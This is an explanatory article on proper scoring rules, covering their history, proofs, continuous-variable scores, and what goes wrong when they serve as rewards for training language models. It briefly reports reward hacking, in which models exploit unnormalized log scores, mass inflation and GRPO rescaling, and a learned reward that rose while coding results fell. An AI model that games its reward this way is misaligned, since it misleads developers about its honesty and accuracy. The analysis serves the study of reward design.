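# Proper scoring rules as training rewards, and what happens outside their domain

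## What a proper scoring rule promises and under which conditions

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than report the probabilities she believes. Meteorologists were the first to use such rules, to grade weather forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. The public forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus grade their users with proper rules.

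In the past few years, researchers have also used proper scoring rules as rewards for training language models. If honest reports earn the highest expected reward, training a model to increase its reward should also push it toward honest probabilities. But each rule is proper only for a stated class of distributions and under some further conditions. A model in training has many more ways to violate these conditions than a person filling in a forecast form.

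### Reports, expected scores and the class

A probabilistic report on tomorrow's weather gives a probability to each possible outcome, say 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. For a quantity such as temperature, the report is a probability distribution over numbers. A scoring rule S gives a report P the reward S(P, x) when the outcome is x. Higher scores are better here, as in the standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent authors, treat the score as a penalty to minimize. Multiplying by minus one converts one convention to the other.

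The forecaster has to commit before she knows x, so the most she can aim for is a high score on average. If she believes the distribution Q, her expected score for reporting P is

S(P, Q) = the average of S(P, x) when x comes from Q.

Now fix a class of distributions. For rain the class is simply every pair of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The rule is proper relative to the class if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q in the class,

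and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same.

Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but only a strictly proper rule makes every other report score worse in expectation. Consider a rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome with the higher reported probability happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes in rain with probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 if she reports that number, but she expects the same score if she reports 0.51 or 0.99. The rule is proper, since she can't raise her expected score by misreporting, but it gives her no reason to prefer the honest number.

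A formula may score many kinds of reports but be proper only on a certain class of them. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore insist on a clear statement of the domain, meaning that class together with any other conditions of the proof.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality has a name, the divergence:

d(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q).

The score a forecaster expects to lose by reporting P while believing Q is never negative under a proper rule. Under a strictly proper rule, it is zero only when P equals Q.

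Q can stand for a belief, as above, or for the frequencies with which things happen in the world. The same inequality that rewards honesty when Q is a belief rewards accuracy when Q is the real frequencies. Training uses real outcomes, so a strictly proper reward is highest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability given whatever information it has. Waghmare and Ziegel state this version as a theorem about conditional distributions.

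### A forecaster who believes 0.7

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and considers reporting 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0. For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. (Many authors add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score but doesn't change any ranking.) The linear score is the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, so a report of 0.7 scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry.

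| Report | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

Under the Brier score, the honest report has the highest expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7, the expected score for a report p is −0.21 − (p − 0.7)². The divergence is therefore the squared distance from the belief, which is 0.04 for hedging at 0.5 and 0.09 for claiming certainty. Under the linear score, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not maximizes their expected reward by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge the linear score's "intuitive appeal" but show that it is also improper for densities, where it encourages forecasters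 to concentrate density at the peak of their believed distribution.

On a rainy day, though, a report of 1.0 also scores better than the honest 0.7 under the Brier score. Propriety concerns the average score, so an overconfident report can still score better on a single outcome.

Propriety is also different from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones, and her average Brier score is −0.21. A second forecaster says 0.6 on 50 days, of which 30 are wet, and 0 on the other 50, which are all dry. She is also perfectly calibrated but scores higher, at −0.12, because her forecasts are more concentrated, a quality Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness. A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness,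 which is much of why it is attractive as a training signal.

### How a language model learns from a reward

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large body of text to give high probability to the tokens that come next. This stage already uses a proper scoring rule, the log score. The network's last step rescales its outputs so that the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, which keeps every report within the class of distributions for which the log score is proper.

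In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model receives a prompt and writes a complete output. A program or a second model gives that output a single number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high reward become more probable. The model doesn't need a correct output to copy. If the prompt asks for the probability of rain, the report is now text, and nothing in the network forces that text to contain a valid probability.

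A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024); *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a separate network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic, as *SVoT* (2026), a more recent application to spatial reasoning, explains, and compares the model's outputs with one another instead. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's account of its reasoning model. Each output i earns a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

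A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes an output more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can usefully move an output's probability. A penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many implementations omit it.

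An output's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the other rewards in its group. When all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) tries to fix. If the reward is flawed, then once every output in a group uses an exploit and earns the same reward for it, the reward no longer pushes the model back toward honest outputs.

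Reinforcement learning is a powerful way to search for outputs that earn reward. DeepSeek-AI trained a first version of its model by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The same search produces reward hacking when the reward is flawed, meaning that the model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the gap between what developers want and the proxy they can compute. DeepSeek-AI observed it with a learned reward for helpfulness, which kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. The newest models may be less prone to such behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes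 tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### What the theorem takes for granted

A strictly proper scoring rule looks like a reward without such a gap, because inside its domain no report earns more on average than the honest one. Six premises stand behind that claim:

1. The report belongs to the class.
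2. The true distribution belongs to the class.
3. The scored event is fixed, and the forecaster has no say in it.
4. The report does not affect the event.
5. The forecaster maximises the plain expected score.
6. The scorer computes the score exactly.

A model trained to maximize reward can break any of these premises without intending to cheat. A sampled output only has to fall outside the rule's domain and earn more reward than its neighbours. The following sections discuss each premise in turn.

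A report that gives probability 1 to rain and also probability 1 to no rain is not a probability distribution, because its total mass, the sum of the probabilities it assigns, is 2 instead of 1. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so this report scores log 1 = 0 whether or not it rains. No legitimate probability can score higher, and an honest report of 0.7 averages about −0.61. The organisers of a forecasting tournament would spot and reject such an entry immediately, but the fault is harder to spot when the report is a computer program meant to define a distribution. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found that models exploited this fault within the first few steps of training.

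The true distribution can lie outside the class for which a scoring rule is proper, even when the report looks ordinary. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a reported cumulative distribution with the outcome at every threshold, is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. If the true distribution has tails so heavy that it has no finite mean, the expected score is minus infinity for every report, so an honest report scores no better than any other.

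The guarantee also requires a fixed event, because the inequality has the same Q on both sides and so compares only reports about the same event. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes rain has probability 0.7 can expect no better than −0.21, while one forecasting for a desert town, where the probability is 0.01, expects about −0.01 for an equally honest report. A forecaster who can choose the town will therefore choose the desert one. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

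A forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people act on it. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank has a 60% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. The distribution of the outcome then depends on the report P, so we write it as Q_P. The forecaster's expected score is now S(P, Q_P), and the theorem does not apply because it compares reports under a single fixed distribution. The report with the highest expected score may be the one that makes the outcome easiest to predict.

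Rescaling a score can break the premise about the plain expected score, even though it looks harmless. Meteorologists, for example, compute skill scores by comparing a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

GRPO also rescales rewards. Suppose a group consists of the three rain reports from the table. Subtracting the group's mean does no harm, because it shifts every reward by the same amount, but dividing by the standard deviation does. The standard deviation is about 0.10 if it rains and 0.31 if it stays dry, so the division multiplies the reward for overconfidence on rainy days by about ten and the penalty for it on dry days by only about three. If it rains on 70% of such days, the average advantage is −0.61 for the report of 0.5, 0.24 for the honest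 0.7 and 0.36 for 1.0, so in this small example a strictly proper reward ends up favouring the overconfident report of 1.0.

Finally, many forecasts exist only as simulated draws, so the scorer has to estimate the score from them. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that the usual method for the log score, smoothing the draws into a density, can be fragile because the result may depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the outcome lands in the tails. The CRPS needs no smoothing, but the number of draws still matters. With a single draw, its sample version reduces to minus the distance between the draw and the outcome. A forecaster then does best by submitting the median of their belief, and an honest random draw from that belief scores lower on average.

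## Scores for a finite list of outcomes, 1950 to 1971

By 1950 meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts. A forecaster often found it easier to work out which forecast the grading formula favoured than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system". His remedy was to have forecasters give a probability to each class of weather, and to grade them by squared error:

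P = (1/n) × the sum, over n occasions and all classes, of (f − E)².

Here f is the probability stated for a class, and E is 1 if the weather fell in that class and 0 if it didn't. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Brier chose mutually exclusive and exhaustive classes, and his first equation requires the probabilities in each forecast to sum to 1.

Brier tried the formula on ten actual rain forecasts, which had a P of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best to say 0.3 every time, which gives a P of 0.42, while saying 0.2 every time gives 0.44. Brier stated the general result that the best constant forecast equals the observed frequencies. This contains the idea of propriety but is not a full theorem on it.

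Two years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score. McCutcheon explains it in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* by counting information. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/4 and then sees rain, that probability rises to 1, a factor of four, so the forecaster gains two bits of information. With base-2 logarithms, the log score is minus the number of bits the forecaster learns from the outcome.

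In 1956 John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, worked on how to pay a forecaster. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a business that pays a weatherman for advice and wants him to reveal his real probabilities and run whatever weather experiments the business would have thought worth their cost. McCarthy's solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business and making a fair side bet with him on the weather. The mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error in McCarthy's paper for the case of only two possible weathers, but McCarthy had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was wrong.

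Psychologists and educators also wanted scoring rules. The spherical score came from psychology in 1964. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the Euclidean length of the vector of reported probabilities. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill studied tests on which students give a probability to each possible answer. They wanted students at any level of knowledge to get the highest expected score only by reporting their honest degrees of belief.

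Leonard Savage's long paper on the subject appeared in December 1971, a few weeks after his death. It grew out of at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, according to a commentary on its last section (Sono 2006, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*).

### Three proofs

Write the report as p = (p_1, ..., p_n), the forecaster's beliefs as q = (q_1, ..., q_n), and the outcome that happens as j. With higher scores better, the three rules are:

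- Log score: log p_j.
- Brier score: minus the sum over all i of (p_i − e_i)², where e_i is 1 for the actual outcome and 0 for the others.
- Spherical score: p_j divided by the square root of the sum of all the p_i².

For the log score, the proof rests on the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Subtract the honest report's expected score from that of some other report p, and apply the inequality to t = p_i/q_i:

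Σ q_i log p_i − Σ q_i log q_i = Σ q_i log(p_i/q_i) ≤ Σ q_i (p_i/q_i − 1) = Σ p_i − Σ q_i.

If p and q are both probability vectors, the two sums on the right are both 1 and cancel. So no report beats the honest one, and a report ties with it only if p_i = q_i for every i. An outcome with q_i = 0 drops out of the left side, and giving it probability only leaves less for the other outcomes. The argument uses the requirement that the report sum to 1 only in its last step, when the two sums cancel.

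For the Brier score, the expected score splits into one term for each outcome. Outcome i happens with probability q_i and otherwise doesn't, so its term is

−[q_i(1 − p_i)² + (1 − q_i)p_i²] = −(p_i − q_i)² − q_i(1 − q_i).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is highest at p_i = q_i. The expected loss from misreporting, summed over the outcomes, is the squared distance between the report and the forecaster's beliefs.

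The expected spherical score is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The only probability vector that points in the direction of q is q itself, so the spherical score is also strictly proper.

### Why only the log score is local

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. The log score is local, while the Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the report divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. Shuford and colleagues proved that, with three or more outcomes, the log score is the only differentiable local score that is proper, up to rescaling and adding a constant.

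McCutcheon gives the argument in a few lines. Suppose the score is f(p_j) for some function f. With three outcomes, the third probability is 1 − p_1 − p_2, so the expected score is

q_1 f(p_1) + q_2 f(p_2) + q_3 f(1 − p_1 − p_2).

If honesty is optimal, the slopes of the expected score in p_1 and p_2 must both be zero at p = q, so q_1 f′(q_1) = q_3 f′(q_3) and q_2 f′(q_2) = q_3 f′(q_3). Therefore q_1 f′(q_1) = q_2 f′(q_2) for every pair of positive probabilities whose sum is less than 1. This means x f′(x) is constant, so f(x) must be a multiple of log x plus a constant. McCutcheon also shows that the proof does not need to assume f is differentiable.

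The argument fails with two outcomes, because it relates f′(q) only to f′(1 − q). The Brier score is then local too, since the probability of rain determines the probability of no rain.

McCutcheon considers locality a strong reason to prefer the log score. In one example, a coin of unknown bias is tossed, and a die is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives heads, tails-then-six and tails-then-another-number the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Beatrice gives them (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads. The Brier score is −0.14 for Amy and −0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy scores lower because of her probabilities for the die, even though it was never rolled. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) also recommends always including the log score, partly because non-local scores can rank a forecast above a rival that gave the actual outcome more probability.

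The log score is also easier to compute when an outcome has many parts. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 2^63 possible brackets. If a forecaster gives probabilities match by match, the log score for the whole bracket is the sum of the 63 match scores, whereas the Brier score needs a probability for each of the 2^63 brackets. The same identity helps with language models, because the log score of a text is the sum of the log scores of its tokens.

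The log score is unbounded, and Shuford and colleagues wondered how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom McCutcheon quotes, objected in 1998 that the score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to wrongly give a very improbable outcome zero probability. McCutcheon replies that even a forecaster who gives the actual outcome one chance in a trillion loses only about 40 bits, and that one who declares it impossible deserves the penalty. An infinite penalty may be fair to a student, but a training algorithm can't average in an infinite reward, so developers often set a minimum for the log score, which changes the rule.

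Selten preferred the Brier score because it is symmetric: reporting p when q is true loses as much expected score as reporting q when p is true. McCutcheon answers with a pair of independent events. One forecaster says 1/2 for an event whose true probability is 1/4, and another says 1/4 for an event whose true probability is 1/2. Their expected Brier losses are equal. If each also forecasts the other event correctly, and both events are scored together as four joint outcomes, their expected Brier scores become −0.750 and −0.766, so their losses now differ. Under the log score, a correct forecast of an independent event adds no loss. For a designer who scores many events jointly, McCutcheon's argument seems better than Selten's.

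### One convex function for each score

McCarthy stated a description of every proper score for finitely many outcomes, and Savage developed it. Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalize it to densities in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971).

For a fixed report p, the expected score Σ q_j S(p, j) is linear in the belief q, so with two outcomes its graph is a straight line. An honest forecaster who believes q has expected score G(q). If the rule is proper, the line for report p touches the graph of G at q = p and never rises above it. G is therefore the maximum of these lines over all reports p, which makes it convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph.

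The construction also runs backwards. Take any convex G, draw its tangent at p, and let the tangent's height at certainty of outcome j be the score for j:

S(p, j) = G(p) + ∇G(p) · (e_j − p).

Here ∇G is the gradient of G, and e_j is the vector with 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere. A tangent to a convex function never rises above the function, so forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. If G is strictly convex, the tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

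For the rain forecaster from the first section, the single-event Brier score gives G(q) = −q(1 − q). At q = 0.7, G has value −0.21 and slope 0.4. Following the tangent to q = 1 gives −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09, the Brier score of a 0.7 report on a wet day. Following it to q = 0 gives −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49, the score of the same report on a dry day.

For the full list of outcomes, G(q) is Σ q_i log q_i for the log score, Σ q_i² − 1 for the Brier score, and the Euclidean length of q for the spherical score. The log score's G is minus the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

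There are as many strictly proper rules as strictly convex functions, and they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Du compares two bell curves as forecasts of an outcome that follows a standard normal distribution. One curve is too wide by some factor, and the other is too narrow by the same factor. The log and quadratic scores rate the wide curve higher, but the spherical score rates the two equally.

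### When the report need not sum to 1

All of this concerns probability vectors. Suppose now that a forecaster may submit any vector of positive numbers and the scorer applies the formula without checking the sum. For a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected scores are:

| Score | Honest report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (1, 1, 1) | (5, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −1.03 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Full Brier | −0.62 | −2.00 | −31.40 |
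| Brier, actual outcome only | −0.40 | 0 | −9.40 |
| Spherical | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Under the log score, the report (1, 1, 1) scores 1.03 higher than the honest report, just as the rain report with a total mass of 2 outscored an honest one. Larger numbers get higher scores, without limit.

If a report has total mass m, dividing every entry by m turns it into an ordinary probability vector, and

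log p_j = log(p_j/m) + log m.

The first term is a legitimate log score, and the second is a bonus for mass that doesn't depend on the outcome. Extra mass raises the score every time, whereas a better forecast raises it only on average over many outcomes. Mass is therefore a much easier signal for a training algorithm to pick up when it compares outputs within a group.

The full Brier score remains proper even if the entries don't have to sum to 1, because the proof doesn't use that constraint. Each entry has its own term, whose expected value is highest at the true probability, so inflating an entry lowers the expected score whatever the other entries are. The terms for outcomes that didn't happen prevent inflation by penalizing any probability placed on those outcomes. For example, a forecast of (1, 1, 1) always scores −2, because two of the three entries are wrong by 1 whatever the outcome.

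A programmer could easily drop those terms and score only the actual outcome, with −(1 − p_j)². With two outcomes and a report that sums to 1, this is the single-event Brier score. With three outcomes, the report (1, 1, 1) always gets a perfect 0. The shorter formula fails even if reports must be probability vectors. A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets the best expected score by reporting roughly (0.61, 0.35, 0.03), which averages −0.387, compared with −0.400 for an honest report. The uniqueness theorem already implied a failure of this kind, since the score is local but not logarithmic.

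Every local score has this problem, because it gets honest answers only when raising one probability means lowering another. If the score is f(p_j) and the entries no longer have to share a fixed total, the expected score is Σ q_i f(p_i), and the forecaster can choose each entry separately. The best entry in every position is then the number that maximizes f, regardless of what the forecaster believes. That number is 1 for −(1 − p_j)², while the log score has no maximum.

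The spherical score falls between these cases. Multiplying a report by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the score by ten, so (5, 3, 2) gets the same score as the honest report. The score is still proper on all positive vectors, but it is no longer strictly proper, because multiples of the honest report, and only those, tie with it. A scorer who needs probabilities can recover them by dividing each entry by the total.

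### Subtracting the total mass

The proof for the log score also contains its repair. Before anyone assumes that the report sums to 1, the inequality is

Σ q_i log p_i − Σ q_i log q_i ≤ Σ p_i − 1,

where the 1 is the sum of the beliefs. Moving the right-hand side across gives

Σ q_i log p_i − Σ p_i + 1 ≤ Σ q_i log q_i.

The left side is the expected value of a new score,

log p_j − (p_1 + ... + p_n) + 1,

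and the right side is what an honest forecaster expects. The honest vector is therefore optimal among all positive vectors. It is also the only optimum, because log t = t − 1 only at t = 1. Calculus gives the same answer: the slope of the expected score in p_i is q_i/p_i − 1, which is zero exactly when p_i = q_i.

For a report that sums to 1, the correction is zero, leaving the ordinary log score. The report (1, 1, 1) now scores −2 and (5, 3, 2) averages −7.73, against −1.03 for the honest report. A report with the right proportions but total mass m scores m − 1 − log m less than the honest one, which is 0.31 less for a mass of 2 and 0.19 less for a mass of 0.5. Small errors in the mass lower the score only slightly. A report that sums to 1.1 loses about 0.005, whereas it would have gained about 0.095 under the uncorrected log score.

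The same correction follows from a general formula that Waghmare and Ziegel give for scores built from a sum of concave functions of the individual probabilities. With their loss multiplied by minus one, the concave function that produces the log score gives log p_j + 1 − Σ p_i. The last two terms cancel on probability vectors, so authors who consider only those vectors have no reason to include them.

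In Savage's picture, the log score fixes the convex function G only on vectors that sum to 1, so a scorer who accepts other vectors has to extend G. The extension Σ (p_i log p_i − p_i) + 1 gives the mass-corrected score, which makes a total mass of 1 strictly optimal. The extension Σ p_i log(p_i/m), where m is the total mass, gives log(p_j/m), which normalises the report before scoring it. Like the spherical score, this score does not depend on total mass.

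Either way, the scorer has to know the total mass, so the score is no longer local. With three outcomes, the scorer adds three numbers. With a vast or infinite number of outcomes, the sum may be the hardest part of the computation.

### Dominance, and why the log score escapes it

A well-known group of theorems appears to rule out the success of (1, 1, 1). De Finetti called a set of probability judgements coherent if it obeys the probability calculus. He showed that under squared error, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that dominates it, meaning that the alternative scores better whatever happens.

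Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended this result to a broad class of scores. In their example, event E can happen only if F does, yet a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55. The coherent forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F has a lower squared-error penalty in all three possible cases: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only F does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does. They also proved the converse, that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case.

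The proof is geometric. Each possible state of the world corresponds to a vector of 0s and 1s recording which events happened, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these vectors. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one brings it closer to every one of these vectors, and so improves its score in every state. Squared error uses ordinary distance, while other proper scores need a different measure, called a Bregman divergence. With three exclusive outcomes, the nearest coherent forecast to (1, 1, 1) is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and moving to it raises the Brier score from −2 to −0.67 whichever outcome occurs.

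The theorem has four conditions:

1. There are finitely many events.
2. Every number in the forecast lies between 0 and 1.
3. The total penalty is a sum with one term for each event, including events that did not happen.
4. Each term is a continuous, strictly proper score for its own yes-or-no event.

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) also connects coherence with a class of strictly proper scores when finitely many scores are summed.

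Predd and colleagues do include a logarithmic score, but theirs also scores the events that don't happen. An event given probability x scores log x if it happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't. Under this version (1, 1, 1) scores minus infinity, because it assigns probability 1 to two outcomes that didn't occur. The log score of an unnormalised vector uses only the term for the actual outcome. An outcome of probability q then contributes q log x to the expected score, and that contribution is highest at x = 1 for every positive q. Each term is therefore improper on its own, and the fourth condition fails.

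The requirement of a separate term for each event proved unnecessary. According to Pruss (2021), *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Richard Pettigrew announced a theorem without it, but his proof had flaws, and Michael Nielsen and Pruss each found a correct one. Pruss then replaced continuity with the weakest sufficient condition, which is roughly that the set of attainable scores has no gaps along the edge facing higher scores.

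These later theorems don't cover the ordinary log score, because they require propriety on a larger class of reports. A forecaster whose beliefs form a probability vector must expect a strictly better score from reporting it than from any report that isn't a probability vector. Pruss also assumes that scores have a finite upper limit, which the log score lacks if entries may exceed 1. Even with entries capped at 1, the log score fails the propriety condition. The report (1, 1, 1) scores 0 whatever the outcome, while the honest report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) always scores below 0. A forecaster with those beliefs therefore expects more from (1, 1, 1), and the incoherent report dominates the coherent one, which is the reverse of what the theorems establish for the scores they cover.

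McCutcheon considers only coherent forecasters and thinks the inaccuracy of an incoherent report should remain undefined. A philosophical argument can leave it undefined, but a training program has to return a number or reject the output. It can safely return the mass-corrected log score, because dividing a report by its total mass m raises that score by m − 1 − log m whichever outcome occurs, and this amount is positive for every m except 1.

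## Scores for continuous quantities, 1976 to 2007

Tomorrow's temperature can take any value in a range, so a forecaster can't list a probability for every outcome. She can instead report a density p, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval, or a cumulative distribution F, where F(y) is the probability that the temperature is at most y. Unlike a probability, a density can be larger than 1, so its log score can be above 0, the upper limit for a list of outcomes.

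Meteorologists and decision analysts worked out most of the theory in the 1970s. Matheson and Winkler constructed what is now called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), and published the journal version as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976). Gneiting and Raftery brought the scores for continuous quantities into one framework in a 2005 report, which became a journal article in 2007, and gave the class of distributions for which each score is proper.

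| Score | Reward when x happens | Strictly proper for | Expected loss from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | log p(x) | distributions with a density | ∫ q log(q/p) |
| Quadratic | 2p(x) − ∫ p² | distributions with a square-integrable density | ∫ (p − q)² |
| CRPS | −∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy | distributions with a finite mean | ∫ (F − G)² |

Here p and F are the reported density and cumulative distribution, and q and G are the true ones. The indicator 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when the threshold y is at or above the outcome x, and 0 otherwise. A density is square-integrable if the area under its square is finite.

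### Two scores for densities

The proof for the log score carries over from the finite case, with integrals in place of sums. A report with total mass m still receives a bonus of log m.

For the quadratic score, the expected reward is

2∫ pq − ∫ p² = ∫ q² − ∫ (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is best at p = q. The equation holds even if p takes negative values or its total mass isn't 1, so the honest density beats every other square-integrable function. If the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a forecaster who reports a constant height c on that interval has an expected score of 2c − c², which is highest at c = 1. A report with c = 4 has a total mass of 4 and an expected score of −8. Under the log score, the same report gets 1.39 and the honest one gets 0.

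Unlike a list of probabilities, a density can also be changed without changing the distribution it describes. Raising a bell curve's value at exactly 3 to a million doesn't change the area under the curve, so the new curve describes the same distribution, but it earns a log score of 13.8 if the outcome is exactly 3. Gneiting and Raftery rule this out by defining the density at a point as the limit of a small ball's probability divided by its size, as the ball shrinks around that point. For a truly continuous quantity the change gains nothing, because the outcome has no chance of being exactly 3, but recorded data can take that exact value.

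### Spikes on rounded data

Suppose the outcome is a whole number from 0 to 10, with all eleven equally likely. A forecaster who must submit a density could spread her probability evenly from −0.5 to 10.5. Or she could put a narrow normal curve on each whole number, with a weight of 1/11 each. If the curves have width (standard deviation) s, the log score is then

−log 11 − log(s√(2π)) = −3.32 − log s,

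whichever number comes up.

| Report | Log score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat density from −0.5 to 10.5 | −2.40 | 0.09 |
| Spikes of width 0.1 | −1.01 | 0.47 |
| Spikes of width one millionth | 10.50 | about 46,900 |

Making the spikes ten times narrower always adds 2.30 to the log score, so no report is best. The same step multiplies the quadratic score by ten. The quadratic score's tolerance of odd reports doesn't help here, because every report in the table is a proper density with total mass 1. The problem is that the true distribution lies outside the class, since a quantity that takes only whole values has no density.

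All three reports also contain the same information about which whole number will come up. A forecaster can raise her average score by adding a spike without knowing which number will come up. If she starts from the flat density and moves 1% of her probability into a spike of width one millionth at the number 7, she gains about 10.7 when 7 comes up, which happens one time in eleven, and loses 0.01 otherwise. Her average log score rises from −2.40 to −1.44.

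*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes a contest that tested whether machine learning methods could give good probabilistic predictions instead of single best guesses. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the problem of artificially high densities on the target values emerged in this contest, at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Rounding is also very common. Prices come in cents, ages in years and temperatures in tenths of a degree, and music software may record how long a pianist holds a note as a whole number of ticks of about five milliseconds. Training a network on such data with the log score of a density risks rewarding it for learning the grid of rounded values.

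One fix is to score a value's probability instead of its density. If the scorer adds up the probability within half a unit of the recorded number, every report in the table gets a probability of 1/11 and a log score of −2.40, so the width of the spikes no longer affects the score. This works only if the scorer knows how the data were rounded.

A platform that uses the log score, as Metaculus does, could instead put a ceiling on the density. This limits how much spikes can raise the score but doesn't remove the incentive to report them. With a ceiling of 10, the forecaster can replace her spikes with eleven blocks of height 10 and width 1/110, and she still scores log 10 = 2.30. A floor on the density prevents an infinite penalty when an outcome that the forecaster ruled out occurs. If no density may fall below 0.001, no score falls below −6.9. But a forecaster whose honest density lies outside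 either limit can't submit it. Her best option is the allowed density with the smallest expected loss, measured as in the first row of the earlier table.

### The CRPS, one threshold at a time

Matheson and Winkler also objected that density scores depend on the density at the precise outcome and ignore how much probability lies nearby. Their alternative starts with the yes-or-no question of whether the quantity will be at most some threshold u. The forecaster has already given a probability for this, F(u), which the experimenter can grade with the Brier score for a single event. If she doesn't know which threshold the experimenter will use, she should be honest at all of them. The experimenter could draw a threshold at random and pay the score for that one, but Matheson and Winkler preferred to pay the average over all thresholds. The CRPS is the version that gives all thresholds equal weight.

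The experimenter can also weight the thresholds, for example to make the forecaster think harder about floods than about ordinary river levels. Some binary scores, such as the log score, need a weight because the unweighted integral over all thresholds may not exist.

Propriety follows from the calculation for a single event. At threshold y, the expected score is

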